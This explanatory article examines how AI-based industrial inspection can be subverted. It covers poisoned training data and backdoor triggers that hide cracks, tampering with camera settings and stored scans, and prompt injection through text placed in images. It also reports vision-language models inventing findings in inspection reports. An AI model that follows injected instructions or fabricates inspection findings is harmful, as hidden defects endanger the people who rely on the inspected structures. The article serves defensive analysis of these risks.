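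SoftPatch, an earlier method from the same team, cleans the memory before the detector uses it. It measures how isolated each training patch is from similar patches and removes the most isolated 15%. It weights the rest so that matching a suspicious patch lowers the anomaly score less. SoftPatch+ combines two measures of isolation to handle heavier contamination. With 10% recurring defects, SoftPatch restored the AUROC to 98.1% and SoftPatch+ to 97.6%. On the VisA benchmark with 8% defects, SoftPatch+ raised the AUROC from 74.6% to 91.0%, compared with 94.6% for PatchCore trained on clean data.

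*BAAF* (McIntosh and Albu, 2026) describes Bootstrap Aggregation Anomaly Filtering, which works with any detector trained on normal examples. The filter randomly divides the training pictures into several groups, usually four, and trains a separate detector on each. Each detector then checks the pictures in the other groups. The filter removes a picture if most of the detectors that were not trained on it flag it, and a final detector trains on the rest.

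The table gives AUROCs on MVTec AD for five of the eight detectors they tried, again with the same defects in training and testing.

| Detector | How it represents normal parts | Clean training data | 10% defects | 10% defects, with BAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyDINO | Memory of patches | 99.1% | 67.1% | 95.1% |
| PatchCore | Memory of patches | 99.5% | 77.2% | 98.3% |
| PaDiM | Statistical distribution of patches | 89.7% | 64.8% | 85.3% |
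| EfficientAD | Student network that copies a teacher | 98.9% | 88.8% | 96.6% |
| Dinomaly | Network that reconstructs normal parts | 99.2% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Average of all eight | | 96.2% | 76.2% | 93.3% |

PatchCore with BAAF reached 93.8% even when 40% of the training pictures contained defects. On clean training data, BAAF slightly lowered the average AUROC of the eight detectors, from 96.2% to 94.5%. It makes training take 5 to 13 times as long but doesn't slow inspection.

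However, these results are for accidental contamination. The filters rely on defects being rare and seldom looking alike, and an attacker can violate the second condition by planting the same defect many times. If 20 nearly identical pictures are spread over four groups, the chance that a given group has no copy to compare with a picture from another group is about 0.4%, by a simple calculation. Almost every detector would then learn the defect as normal and fail to flag it. McIntosh and Albu did test training data whose defects came mainly from one category per object, and PatchCore with BAAF still reached 97.8%, but two different scratches resemble each other less than two photographs of the same scratch do.

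### The same weakness in plant records

Contamination also affects detectors that read sensor values instead of pictures. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on records of normal operation from a water-treatment test plant. They mixed in readings taken during attacks on the plant, equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal data. These detectors look for attacks rather than cracks, but they learn what is normal in much the same way as detectors that inspect images.

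The study measures performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | What it compares | F1, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 | Attacks missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a network reconstructs a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 | 20% |
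| Local outlier factor | Density of similar readings | 0.876 | 0.660 | 14% |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 0.674 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar readings | 0.848 | 0.648 | 23% |
| Support vector machine | A boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis | The main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 | 31% |
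| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 | 42% |

Contamination of 1% cut the F1 score of the local outlier factor from 0.876 to about 0.398. The nearest-neighbour and angle-based detectors also lost more than half their scores. All three compare each reading with the stored readings closest to it, so one planted example can make an attack look normal. The steadier detectors summarise the whole data set, which reduces the effect of a few false entries but also loses detail. Isolation forest's score did not fall under contamination, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider principal component analysis and the support vector machine the best compromise.

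The way they divided the data may exaggerate the damage. For most of the detectors, they assigned readings to training and testing at random, so a planted reading could come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps moments earlier. That resembles PatchCore's severe case, in which the same defect appears in both training and testing. The results may also understate the damage, because they gave every detector a clean, labelled set for choosing its threshold, which a facility with a corrupted archive may not have. Adding random noise to some normal readings did little harm, but they tested only one strength.

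### Hiding a crack behind a patch of light

In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues put a backdoor into a model that detects cracks in video of laser welding. They made real cracks in thin steel by pulling on it during welding, filmed it, and used a simulated patch of light as the trigger. Without an attack, the model classified 99.3% of video frames correctly. The backdoored models still classified about 99% of ordinary frames correctly but missed more than 90% of the frames that showed both a crack and the light.

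An attacker who changed labels from "crack" to "no crack" had to falsify only about 2% of the training frames, while one who left every label correct had to alter roughly 40% to 50% to get a similar result. When 70% of the frames were altered with their labels left correct, the attack succeeded on every cracked frame, but accuracy on ordinary frames fell to 92%, which might make the owner suspicious.

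These success rates are per frame, not per weld. Huo and colleagues plot one example in which the attacked models still raised an alarm, but more than 100 frames late. The camera recorded 778 frames a second, so the delay was about a sixth of a second, during which the laser welded roughly 3 millimetres. An operator who rejected any weld with at least one frame flagged as cracked would still have rejected this one. The delay matters more if the system has to stop the laser as soon as a crack forms.

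Stray light is also an odd choice of trigger. It is common in welding, so it is unlikely to raise suspicion, but it can also set off the backdoor when no attacker is present. Each defect missed this way gives the owner another chance to notice the problem.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes backdoors that hide faults, raise false alarms, or report a fault in the wrong place, which would send a repair crew to the wrong part of a network. In the paper's simulated power grid, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean data from 87% to 84%. The attacker in this study takes part in training the model, so the result applies more to a dishonest supplier or partner than to an outsider.

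### The metal plate at CEA-List

The experiment closest to real structural health monitoring comes from CEA-List, a French research institute, where researchers fixed a ring of piezoelectric sensors to a metal plate. The sensors convert voltage into vibration and back, so they can send waves through the plate and record how a defect disturbs them. A neural network estimates the defect's position and radius from an image made from the signals.

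*Deceiving Defect Detection*, a set of slides from a Paris workshop in September 2025, gives the details. The training data consisted of 1,810 simulated samples and 68 × 4, or 272, experimental ones. Training minimised

L = (position error)² + β · (radius error)²

where β sets how much the radius counts. The attack aimed to push the estimated radius below 1 millimetre, the size under which nobody would intervene. The researchers made a second version of every sample, added the trigger to it and set its radius to zero. Half of the training data was therefore false, far more than a careless or dishonest labeller could usually slip in.

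The attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases when the digital trigger, a pattern added to the image, was fixed, and in 85.7% when it varied. It succeeded in 51.8% of cases with a physical trigger, an object placed on the plate. These percentages match 55, 48 and 29 successes in 56 tests. If the test was that small, the physical result has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

When no trigger was present, the poisoned models located defects about as well as the clean one. Their average error in the radius was between 1.54 and 2.06 millimetres, compared with 1.51 for the clean model. The model poisoned with the physical trigger apparently had the highest error. The slides describe the loss as slight, but a careful acceptance test could detect an increase of a third.

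The physical trigger was harder to use because the object disturbs the same waves that carry the evidence of the defect. A digital pattern does not change the plate. With the object in place, the false samples demanded the correct position from a distorted image, which conflicted with what the model was learning from the clean samples. The researchers therefore removed the position error from the false samples and minimised

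L(clean samples) + γ · β · (radius error on samples with the trigger)²

where γ sets the weight of the attack. This protected the position estimates, but the attack still failed when the defect hid the object from the waves or the object hid the defect.

In earlier work on photographs, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed that a physical trigger loses much of its effect when its position or appearance differs from training. Wenger and colleagues tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. Six worked more than 90% of the time when the attacker controlled 15% to 25% of the training data. The seventh, earrings, did worse because the models relied little on the edges of the face. Unlike sunglasses, which leave the rest of the face unchanged, an object on the plate can alter the signal from a defect some distance away.

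The 51.8% success rate is hard to interpret because the clean model's average error of 1.51 millimetres is larger than the 1-millimetre threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the clean model would estimate a defect with a true radius of 2 millimetres as below the threshold about 30% of the time, one of 3 millimetres about 15% of the time, and one of 5 millimetres less than 2% of the time. Ordinary error could therefore account for part of the success rate if the test defects were small. The attack lowered the estimated radius of every defect, which random error would be unlikely to do, but the object might also distort a clean model's estimates. Comparing the poisoned model with a clean one on the same plate with the same object would measure the backdoor's own effect. Even without a backdoor, owners should not rely on a model with an average error of 1.51 millimetres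 to determine whether a defect exceeds 1 millimetre.

In June 2026, CEA-List announced that the attack now succeeded in more than 80% of physical cases and more than 90% of digital ones, while the model behaved normally on ordinary data. The team was preparing a paper. The September slides had proposed a better way to balance the two training goals and predicted a high success rate for an attacker who knew where to put the object. The difference matters for safety because better training would make the attack more reliable wherever the defect was, while better placement might require the attacker to know where the defect is.

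### How false examples get in

Companies often send pictures to outside labellers, and the steel study suggests that this is risky, since false labels did far more damage than altered pictures. In a collection of 1,800 pictures, 12% is 216 labels, which one person could easily supply. An honest labeller who consistently mistakes a type of crack for a scratch produces the same kind of data.

Many developers also start from shared datasets. NEU-DET, a public dataset, has 1,800 images of six kinds of steel-surface defect. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection Model (NEU-DET)*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a detector already trained on it. This is an ordinary product, not a suspected attack, but anyone who builds on such a model takes on the mistakes in its data and has to trust whoever trained it.

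The largest pretrained networks are too expensive for most companies to train, so developers download them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackdoorIDS* that an attacker can release a tampered vision encoder (a network that turns pictures into features) or poison the web pictures that an honest developer uses to train one. An inspection system that uses a downloaded encoder unchanged, as Khan and Krawczyk's detector uses DINOv2, would keep any backdoor the encoder contains. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists the spread of backdoors through pretrained encoders among the practical gaps in research.

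In a memory-based detector, such a backdoor could probably cause false alarms more easily than it could hide cracks. If the trigger makes an image's features unusual, the anomaly score rises. To hide a crack, the trigger would have to make the features match those of the owner's sound parts, which whoever tampered with the encoder may never have seen.

Bad data can also enter the training set when a model is retrained on the inspection system's own records. Ozbek and colleagues describe how abnormal readings end up in a "normal" archive: somebody forgets a label, the recorded times of an event are slightly off, or software merges two exports incorrectly. An intruder could also alter the historian, the database that stores a plant's readings. The model's own mistakes can contaminate the records too. If it misses the crack in weld G and no one checks, the weld is recorded as sound, and the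 next model is trained on its photograph as an example of a sound weld. That model is then more likely to miss the crack, and the error can last for years.

### Tracing and filtering the data

On 22 May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on these risks. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages owners and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends keeping a signed ledger of where data came from and how it changed, with entries that can be added but not deleted. Data suppliers and users should compute cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes, and each person who revises the data should sign the revision. A cropped or resized picture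 that the owner keeps for training should get its own ledger entry.

These measures stop an outsider from quietly altering a stored picture or label, but they don't stop a labeller from signing a false label. They help more once a dishonest or careless labeller is discovered, because the owner can find everything that person labelled, remove it and retrain the model. Without a record of who labelled what, the owner may have to discard the whole dataset.

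NSA advises users of downloaded models to obtain assurances about the training data and to consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data. A supplier who has failed to detect a backdoor could still honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromises. NSA also calls for verifying and validating a model again whenever new data or user feedback is added to it. This applies to systems that retrain on inspectors' corrections, where a developer who tests the model only before its first use would miss contamination from later rounds.

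Filtering works best against mistakes, as the results for SoftPatch+ and BAAF show. Its success against a backdoor depends on how the attacker built the false examples. A second person who relabels a sample of the pictures can find cracked welds marked "no crack". But if only 2% of the examples are false, a sample of 50 pictures has a 36% chance of containing none. Relabelling cannot detect the other version of Huo and colleagues' attack, in which every label is true. However, that version altered nearly half of the frames, so simply comparing their brightness with earlier recordings might reveal it.

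A small trusted reference set avoids some of these problems. *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026) trained PatchCore on 108 pictures of sound parts, outlined by hand. Several people can check 108 pictures independently, which is impractical for 100,000. An owner can train on such a set or use it to test a model trained on less trustworthy data. The set must be inaccessible to anyone who can change the main archive, and its labels must be correct. A photograph can show a misaligned pin but not a crack inside a weld, so building a trusted set of sound welds requires another inspection method or cutting some welds open. A reference set also needs updates when paint, materials or lighting change, and each update could introduce contaminated data.

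### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for a backdoor in the finished model and does not need the training data. It searches for a small pattern that gives the same answer on every picture. If M is a mask that marks which pixels to replace, and T is the replacement, the search will

minimise over M and T the average of L( (1 − M)·x + M·T, t; θ ) + λ · (size of M)

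where t is the suspected target answer and λ sets the penalty for a large pattern. The user repeats the search for each possible answer. In an honest model, turning every picture into "sound" should take a large change. If a tiny pattern suffices, it may be a trigger.

CEA-List's model outputs a number instead of a class, so there is no short list of answers to try. The researchers adapted the method to numerical estimates and found it relatively easy to identify a model with a digital trigger, though only "under strong assumptions". In general, the method needs access to the model's internals, a set of clean inputs, a good guess at the answer the attacker wants, and a trigger that behaves like a small pattern at a fixed place in the image. An inspection owner can often guess the answer, since the obvious choice is "no defect" or "radius zero". A supplier that provides only an online service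 may not give the owner access to the internals.

The assumption that a trigger is a compact pattern is weakest for physical triggers. An object on a metal plate changes the waves across the structure, so its effect on the image may not be compact. Wenger and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and three other defences did not perform as expected against physical objects used as triggers in face recognition. The defences mostly assume that pictures with a trigger produce different activity inside the model from clean pictures, which was not true for these objects. The search can also raise false suspicion about an untampered model. If the defects are in the same place in every test picture, a patch of plain metal that covers them will make the model classify every picture as "sound".

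BackdoorIDS checks individual pictures while the system is in use. It randomly covers more and more of a picture and tracks the encoder's output. The output changes gradually for an ordinary picture, but if the picture contains a trigger, it stays nearly constant until enough of the trigger is covered, then jumps. In tests on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday photographs, the method caught 83% to 97% of pictures with a trigger but also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. The false alarm rate could be higher for pictures of real defects, since a crack is also a small feature that may dominate the model's output until it is covered.

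## Can the model's output or the stored record be changed afterwards?

Someone who can edit a settings file or a database can hide a defect without deceiving the camera or the model. The camera photographs weld G correctly, the model gives it a score of 0.66, and then somebody changes a number in the settings or the database. This may be the easiest way to hide a defect, because it takes a password or a software flaw but no knowledge of machine learning. False statements can also get into a record without an intruder, because language models have begun to write inspection reports and sometimes invent findings.

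### One changed number

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on its model. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and base this on published cases and their own experience rather than a measured comparison of the two. They also assume that the attacker already has access to the system, which would include an employee with a database password but not a contractor who can only upload photographs.

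The possible edits differ in how many welds they affect and in how much evidence they leave.

| Edit | Welds affected | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 | Every later weld that scores between the two | The stored scores, and any earlier copy of the setting |
| Change the finding from "cracked" to "sound" | Weld G | The score of 0.66, which is above the threshold |
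| Change the finding and the score | Weld G | The photograph, which still scores 0.66 if someone runs the model again |
| Change the finding, the score and the photograph | Weld G | A copy of the original photograph, or a new inspection |

Raising the threshold hides the most cracks, and inspectors may welcome the change. In the earlier example of eight welds, it would hide the crack in weld G but also remove the only false alarm, so the system would seem to have improved.

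A downloaded model can give an attacker the access they need. Some model file formats can carry programs that run when a user opens the file. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of more in early 2025. A developer who opened such a file on a computer connected to the inspection archive could expose the archive, even if the model detected cracks perfectly.

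### Flaws in inspection cameras

Many factories inspect parts with smart cameras, which take a picture, analyse it and signal the result to the production line. On 28 July 2026, the sensor maker SICK (2026) disclosed a flaw in its InspectorP6xx cameras that lets anyone with network access read and change internal files, including configuration files, without logging in. SICK rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. New firmware fixes the flaw in two of the five product groups. For the other three, SICK offers no fix and advises owners to restrict access to the cameras.

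SICK does not describe how changing the files would affect inspection results. But if a camera stores its pass-or-fail limits in them, someone on the factory network could change those limits without altering the model.

An earlier notice from SICK (2025) reported that a remote user with few privileges could run commands on InspectorP8xx cameras and Lector8xx code readers. An update fixes both flaws. In March 2026, SICK (2026) reported that people could also change settings on Lector83x and Lector85x code readers, two families in the same range, without logging in. A code reader identifies a part by its printed code, so someone who tampered with one could attach a correct finding to the wrong part, much as inspectors in New York allegedly did with X-ray films. SICK knew of no public exploits when it published either notice.

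Other cameras will never receive a fix. In September 2025, CISA's *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* warned that flaws in four series of Cognex cameras and their control software could let an attacker steal passwords, modify files or stop the cameras working. The security company Nozomi Networks had found nine flaws while examining a camera model used for part inspection. Cognex considers the products outdated and advises customers to buy newer ones, but SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking* reports that they are still widely used.

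Nozomi Networks describes three ways to attack the camera. Someone on the same part of the network could intercept a login and take over the camera. A user with limited rights could become an administrator. Someone with access only to the engineer's computer could alter the backup copies of the camera's inspection jobs, and the changes would take effect when an administrator restored them. Restoring a backup is the usual remedy after a break-in, so an owner has to check that the backup is genuine before restoring it.

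These flaws do not show that anyone has falsified an inspection. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation of the Cognex flaws, and SecurityWeek notes that the cameras are usually on closed networks that an attacker would have to enter first. Severity scores describe what a flaw makes possible, not how often anyone uses it. The flaws still support Smith and Ingram's argument, because exploiting them does not require a gradient, a trigger or a copy of the training data.

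### Erasing a defect from a stored scan

If an attacker changes a finding, the photograph remains as evidence unless the attacker alters it too. In a hospital experiment, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (*CT-GAN*, 2019) convincingly altered CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, to add or remove signs of lung cancer.

Mirsky and colleagues' software uses generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that the first learns to make better fakes. They trained one such system on scans with cancer and another on healthy scans. The software blanks out a small block of the lung and fills it in, using the cancer-trained system to add a tumour or the healthy-trained one to remove it, and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged.

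Three radiologists examined 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with fake tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those whose tumours the software had removed. After Mirsky and colleagues told them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones. An AI screening model misdiagnosed every altered scan. The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), a later comparison of methods for detecting such tampering.

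The warning helped much less with removed tumours, probably because a fake tumour gives a suspicious expert something to examine, while a removed one leaves ordinary-looking tissue. A removed tumour corresponds to a missed defect in an inspection, which is the more dangerous error. The main weakness of the small pixel changes described earlier is that anyone who looks at the stored picture can still see the crack, and erasing the defect avoids this.

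The team also showed that an attacker could reach the scans. With permission from a working hospital, they covertly connected a device between a CT scanner and the rest of the hospital's network, then intercepted and altered scans on their way to the archive. An internet search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive systems that outsiders could reach directly.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with industrial X-ray or CT images, though parts of the method exist. Cao and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sound parts, and it tended to erase defects from photographs. This was a problem for their defence, but it would be useful to a forger. Developers also add artificial defects to training images. Neither is evidence that the altered images would fool a radiographer who knows what a real weld looks like. A scan of a cast metal part may be easier to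 forge than a lung scan because the parts are nearly identical, but an owner can compare the scan with those of other parts or with the design.

### What the inspection file format protects

Inspection archives have much in common with hospital archives. DICONDE, the standard format for nondestructive testing data, is adapted from DICOM, the format of the scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered. ASTM, the standards body responsible for DICONDE, dates it to 2004 in *Industrial inspection joins the digital age* and describes it as a common format for storing and exchanging images from different testing methods. Its *Standard Practice for Digital Imaging and Communication in Nondestructive Evaluation (DICONDE)* (2022) defines the inspection data and relies on DICOM for the rest.

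A common format helps an engineer open a 20-year-old scan after the scanner's maker has gone out of business, but it doesn't keep intruders out of the archive. The DICONDE standard doesn't cover how a device implements its features or what a system built from several DICONDE devices should be able to do (ASTM, 2022). An archive could therefore follow the standard and still have no access controls.

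Suppliers sometimes describe the protection more broadly. Fujifilm's *What Is DICONDE in NDT Testing?* claims that nobody can alter the raw data during processing, because software stores measurements and brightness changes as separate objects. This helps prevent an inspector from accidentally saving over the original. But it depends on the software following the rules, and an intruder who can write to the file can use a different program. DICOM includes an optional way to sign files digitally, so a buyer should ask whether a DICONDE product uses it. There appears to be no published security test of DICONDE systems like the hospital test.

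### When a language model writes the report

Inspectors have usually written reports themselves, but vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, can now do part of that work. In *GenAU*, Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the manufacturer Bosch, built a single model that decides whether a part is defective, marks where the defect is, names its type and describes it.

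Such models are known to invent things. Malikussaid and Gohar (2026) measured this in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, using 70 drone photographs of wind-turbine blades. GPT-4V, working directly from the photographs, had a hallucination rate of 65%. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so this figure is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The study is more useful for showing how the rate fell as Malikussaid and Gohar gave the language model less to guess.

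Their own system has three stages. A detector finds the defects, a simple program without machine learning turns each one into a line of text with its type and coordinates, and a small language model writes the report from that text. Supplying the coordinates to a large language model cut the share of incorrect statements about location from 58% to 14%. Having the small model look up the relevant repair procedure, instead of recalling one, cut its overall hallucination rate from 18% to 4% and raised the share of recommendations that an expert could trace to the procedure from 41% to 89%.

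Malikussaid and Gohar consider a 4% rate nearly good enough to schedule maintenance without mandatory expert review, which seems too optimistic for safety decisions. The rate apparently counts sentences, so if errors were independent, about a third of ten-sentence reports would contain at least one (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%). They also write that the language model cannot invent a position that contradicts the coordinates it received, which is inconsistent with the 14% they report.

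A low hallucination rate may also hide missed defects. The study's automated grader checks a report's factual accuracy against the detector's output, not against the blade. The detector found 87.5% of defects on average across the four types, so it missed about one in eight. If the detector misses a crack, the language model can write a fluent report that leaves the crack out, and the grader will find no error.

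The training data has a similar weakness. A larger language model wrote the 947 example reports. A consultant checked 95 of them and rejected 17, which the team replaced. If the unchecked reports were bad at the same rate, about 150 bad ones remained in the training set.

Such errors matter more when other software acts on the report. The system produces data fields that fit standard maintenance databases, including a severity code and an urgency flag that can schedule work automatically. An invented "low urgency" would enter the record in the same form as a measured crack length, and an engineer could not tell from the fields alone which value was measured and which was invented.

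### Words in the picture that the model obeys

A vision-language model can read text in images, but it doesn't reliably distinguish text it should describe from instructions it should follow. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the material the model examines. For weld G, the photograph might contain words telling the model to report that the weld is sound. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies instructions placed in the scene itself, so the attacker needs no access to the text the user types.

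Text added to an image can change a model's answer even when the text is faint. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) put faint text into 500 photographs of cats and dogs and asked a large open model to choose the breed from four options. Without the text, the model was right 91% of the time. When the text changed each pixel by at most 8/255, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for up to 37.6% of the photographs, and at 32/255 it did so for 76.6%. In a preliminary test with plainly visible text, smaller models could read the instructions but did not follow them, so a more capable model can be easier to misdirect.

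Defences help, but less against an attacker who prepares for them. The best simple defence in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) extracts the text from the image separately. Even against attackers who had not adapted to it, this defence let 21%, 6% and 5% of attacks succeed on three models.

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger defence against images with instructions hidden in their pixels. The software looks for activity inside the model that is unusual compared with the activity ordinary images produce. The model answers again without that activity if removing it makes the original answer much less likely, or if that answer is just as likely in reply to an unrelated question, such as one about arithmetic. On four models, the defence cut the average attack success rate from between 86% and 90% to at most 0.6%. Attackers who knew the defence and designed images to survive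 it still succeeded 23% to 26% of the time on the one model tested.

There appears to be no published test of prompt injection on inspection images, and these defences could work less well on them. Serial numbers, chalk marks and warning labels belong in many inspection photographs, so software can't simply delete all text. AVERT might also remove evidence of a real defect, because a crack is itself unusual.

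The design of the system affects how far an injected instruction can reach. GenAU calculates its score for a picture as

s = ½v + ½t

where v comes from the visual map of the defect and t from the model's verdict in words, both adjusted to a common scale. Suppose both are 1.6 for a cracked weld and the threshold is 0.5. If an instruction in the picture lowered t to −2, the score would fall to −0.2 and the system would miss the crack, even if the map still showed it clearly. The map might change too, because it also depends on the language part of the model. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

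In Malikussaid and Gohar's system, by contrast, the language model never receives the picture. Words painted on a blade could at most make the detector report a marking, which the report would then mention. The weak point is the database from which the language model reads repair procedures. Someone who edited a procedure there could change the recommendations in every report that uses it.

A vision-language system can keep some of the same separation. It can take the score, threshold and location directly from the detector, store them in fields that the language model can't write to, and show an inspector the picture beside the text.

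### A chain of three records

Separating the fields does not stop someone from editing them later. To detect that, software can use a cryptographic hash, the short code that changes if a file changes. A hash stored next to its file gives little protection, since an intruder who edits the file can calculate a new hash. Linking the records makes this harder. Each hash covers both its own record and the previous hash:

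hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A toy version with small numbers shows how the chain works. Suppose three inspections of weld G, two years apart, find a crack of 12, 18 and 24 millimetres. Let the hash be the remainder after dividing

223 × (length in millimetres) + 31 × (previous hash)

by 997, starting with a previous hash of 0. The first sum is 223 × 12 = 2,676, which leaves 682. The second is 223 × 18 + 31 × 682 = 25,156, which leaves 231. The third leaves 549.

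An intruder now changes the first length to 17 millimetres, so that the crack seems to have grown more slowly.

| Inspection | Original length | Original hash | Altered length | Rebuilt hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 mm | 682 | 17 mm | 800 |
| Second | 18 mm | 231 | 18 mm | 898 |
| Third | 24 mm | 549 | 24 mm | 289 |

If the intruder changes only the length, the first record no longer matches its stored hash of 682. If they replace that hash with 800, the second record should have a hash of 898, but the archive still contains 231. Each replaced hash creates a mismatch in the next record until the intruder has recalculated every later hash.

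Someone with write access to the whole archive can rebuild the whole chain of hashes. The rebuilt chain of 800, 898 and 289 is consistent, so nobody could tell from the archive alone that it is false. But if the owner had sent the original last hash, 549, to the regulator after the third inspection, the regulator could compare it with 289 and detect the change. The regulator needs to keep only that one number and never has to see the photographs.

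The outside copy also reveals a deletion at the end of the chain. If someone removes the third record, the first two still match each other, but the chain now ends in 231, which doesn't match the outside copy. The outside copy cannot protect records that the owner added after sending it, so the longer the owner waits between copies, the more recent records an intruder could rewrite.

The toy function has only 997 possible hashes, so anyone could find another record with the same hash. SHA-256, which is widely used in practice, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files that share one.

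### Signatures, timestamps and logs

A digital signature adds proof of origin. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the secret key to calculate a code from the record's hash, and anyone can check that code with the public key. An intruder can rebuild a chain of plain hashes but can't sign the new versions without the secret key. The protection depends on where the key is stored. If a camera stores its own key, an intruder who can run commands on the camera may be able to make it sign a false picture.

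When a file is signed also matters, because a signature can reveal only changes made after it was added. In the hospital test, the scan was altered on its way to the archive, so a signature added by the archive would have certified the altered version, while one added by the scanner would have exposed the change. The same applies to a drone photograph that passes through a tablet, a contractor's laptop and an online service before it reaches the owner.

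A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that signs the record's hash together with the current time. It proves that the record existed by then, so nobody can invent an inspection after a failure and date it to the year before. The measurement itself could be older than the timestamp, since someone could photograph a weld in March and request the timestamp in June. A dishonest owner could also get timestamps for two versions of a report, one calling the weld sound and the other calling it cracked, and later produce whichever suited them. Numbering the reports in a shared log would reveal that there were two.

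An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. To correct a crack length, the inspector adds an entry with the new value and the reason, and the old one stays readable. Ordinary software can enforce this rule only against people who can't bypass it. CISA's 2022 advisory *Cognex 3D-A1000 Dimensioning System* warned that attackers could falsify a camera's password log, which an investigator would consult after a break-in. Logs are therefore safer if the device immediately sends each entry to a separate system with different administrators.

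Smith and Ingram recommend checksums (a kind of hash) or digital signatures for downloaded models too. An owner can protect the threshold, the preprocessing software and the camera's backup jobs in the same way. A signed settings file would reveal the unannounced threshold change from 0.50 to 0.70, as long as the system checks the signature before each run and the person who wants the change doesn't hold the key.

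These tools show at most that a record has not changed since someone signed, timestamped or logged it, not that it was true. A duplicate X-ray film filed under another weld's name and a report with an invented finding can both carry valid signatures and timestamps.

### Do blockchains or signed photographs go further?

A blockchain is a hash chain shared by several parties, with rules for agreeing on each new entry. Like the regulator's copy described above, it makes tampering harder because an intruder who rebuilds one copy still has to rebuild the others. This could be worthwhile when an owner, a contractor and an insurer share records and none of them trusts another to keep the archive. If one company controls all the copies, it can rebuild them all, so the blockchain is no safer than the company's own database. Sending the latest hash to an independent party every day gives much of the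 same protection at far less cost.

Blockchain proposals often store only hashes on the chain, because photographs and ultrasonic data are too large. If the owner loses the original files, the hashes can't restore them. A blockchain also doesn't correct a false finding, and may make it look more credible because people describe the record as tamper-proof.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed information to a photograph, which can include the device that took it, the time, and edits made in compatible software. A hash ties this information to the picture, so a later change to the pixels invalidates the signature unless the editing program adds a new signed entry.

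Signing photographs in the camera would help inspection most when an owner requires an intact signature from a known camera. The inspector in Gurugram who used AI to make a dumping site look clean in photographs could not have given the edited versions such a signature without the camera's key. But he could have photographed a clean street somewhere else, or a screen showing the edited picture. An ordinary signing camera would have given either photograph a valid signature, because the camera did take it.

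A missing signature proves little, because most genuine pictures have none and many programs remove signatures when they save or share a file. Network Rail could not have dismissed the picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster just because it was unsigned, since a passer-by's photograph of real damage would probably have been unsigned too.

### What to keep

A signature cannot establish that a finding is true, so a later examiner needs enough material to test the finding again. The final verdict, "weld G: sound", is almost useless for this.

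| What to keep | For weld G | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Full-size photograph, camera number and settings | See what the camera recorded before any processing |
| Evidence of identity | Weld number, position, wider view of the girder | Check that the picture shows weld G |
| Software and model | Versions and hashes of the preprocessing software and the model | Run the same analysis again |
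| Score and threshold | 0.66 and 0.50, with who set the threshold, when and why | Find a verdict that doesn't match its score, or a changed limit |
| Human review | Reviewer's name, what they saw, their decision and the probe measurement | Separate the person's finding from the model's |
| AI-written text | Model version, instructions, retrieved procedures, first draft and edits | Trace an invented statement to its source |
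| Changes | Old value, new value, author, time and reason | Reconstruct the record as it stood on any date |

Owners may want to save space by keeping only the smaller image that the model received. In the wind-turbine study, the original photographs measured 5,280 by 2,970 pixels, and the versions for the detector measured 640 by 640, about one thirty-eighth of the pixels. If shrinking a photograph erased a hairline crack, the blade would look sound in the smaller version, and no one could discover the mistake from that image.

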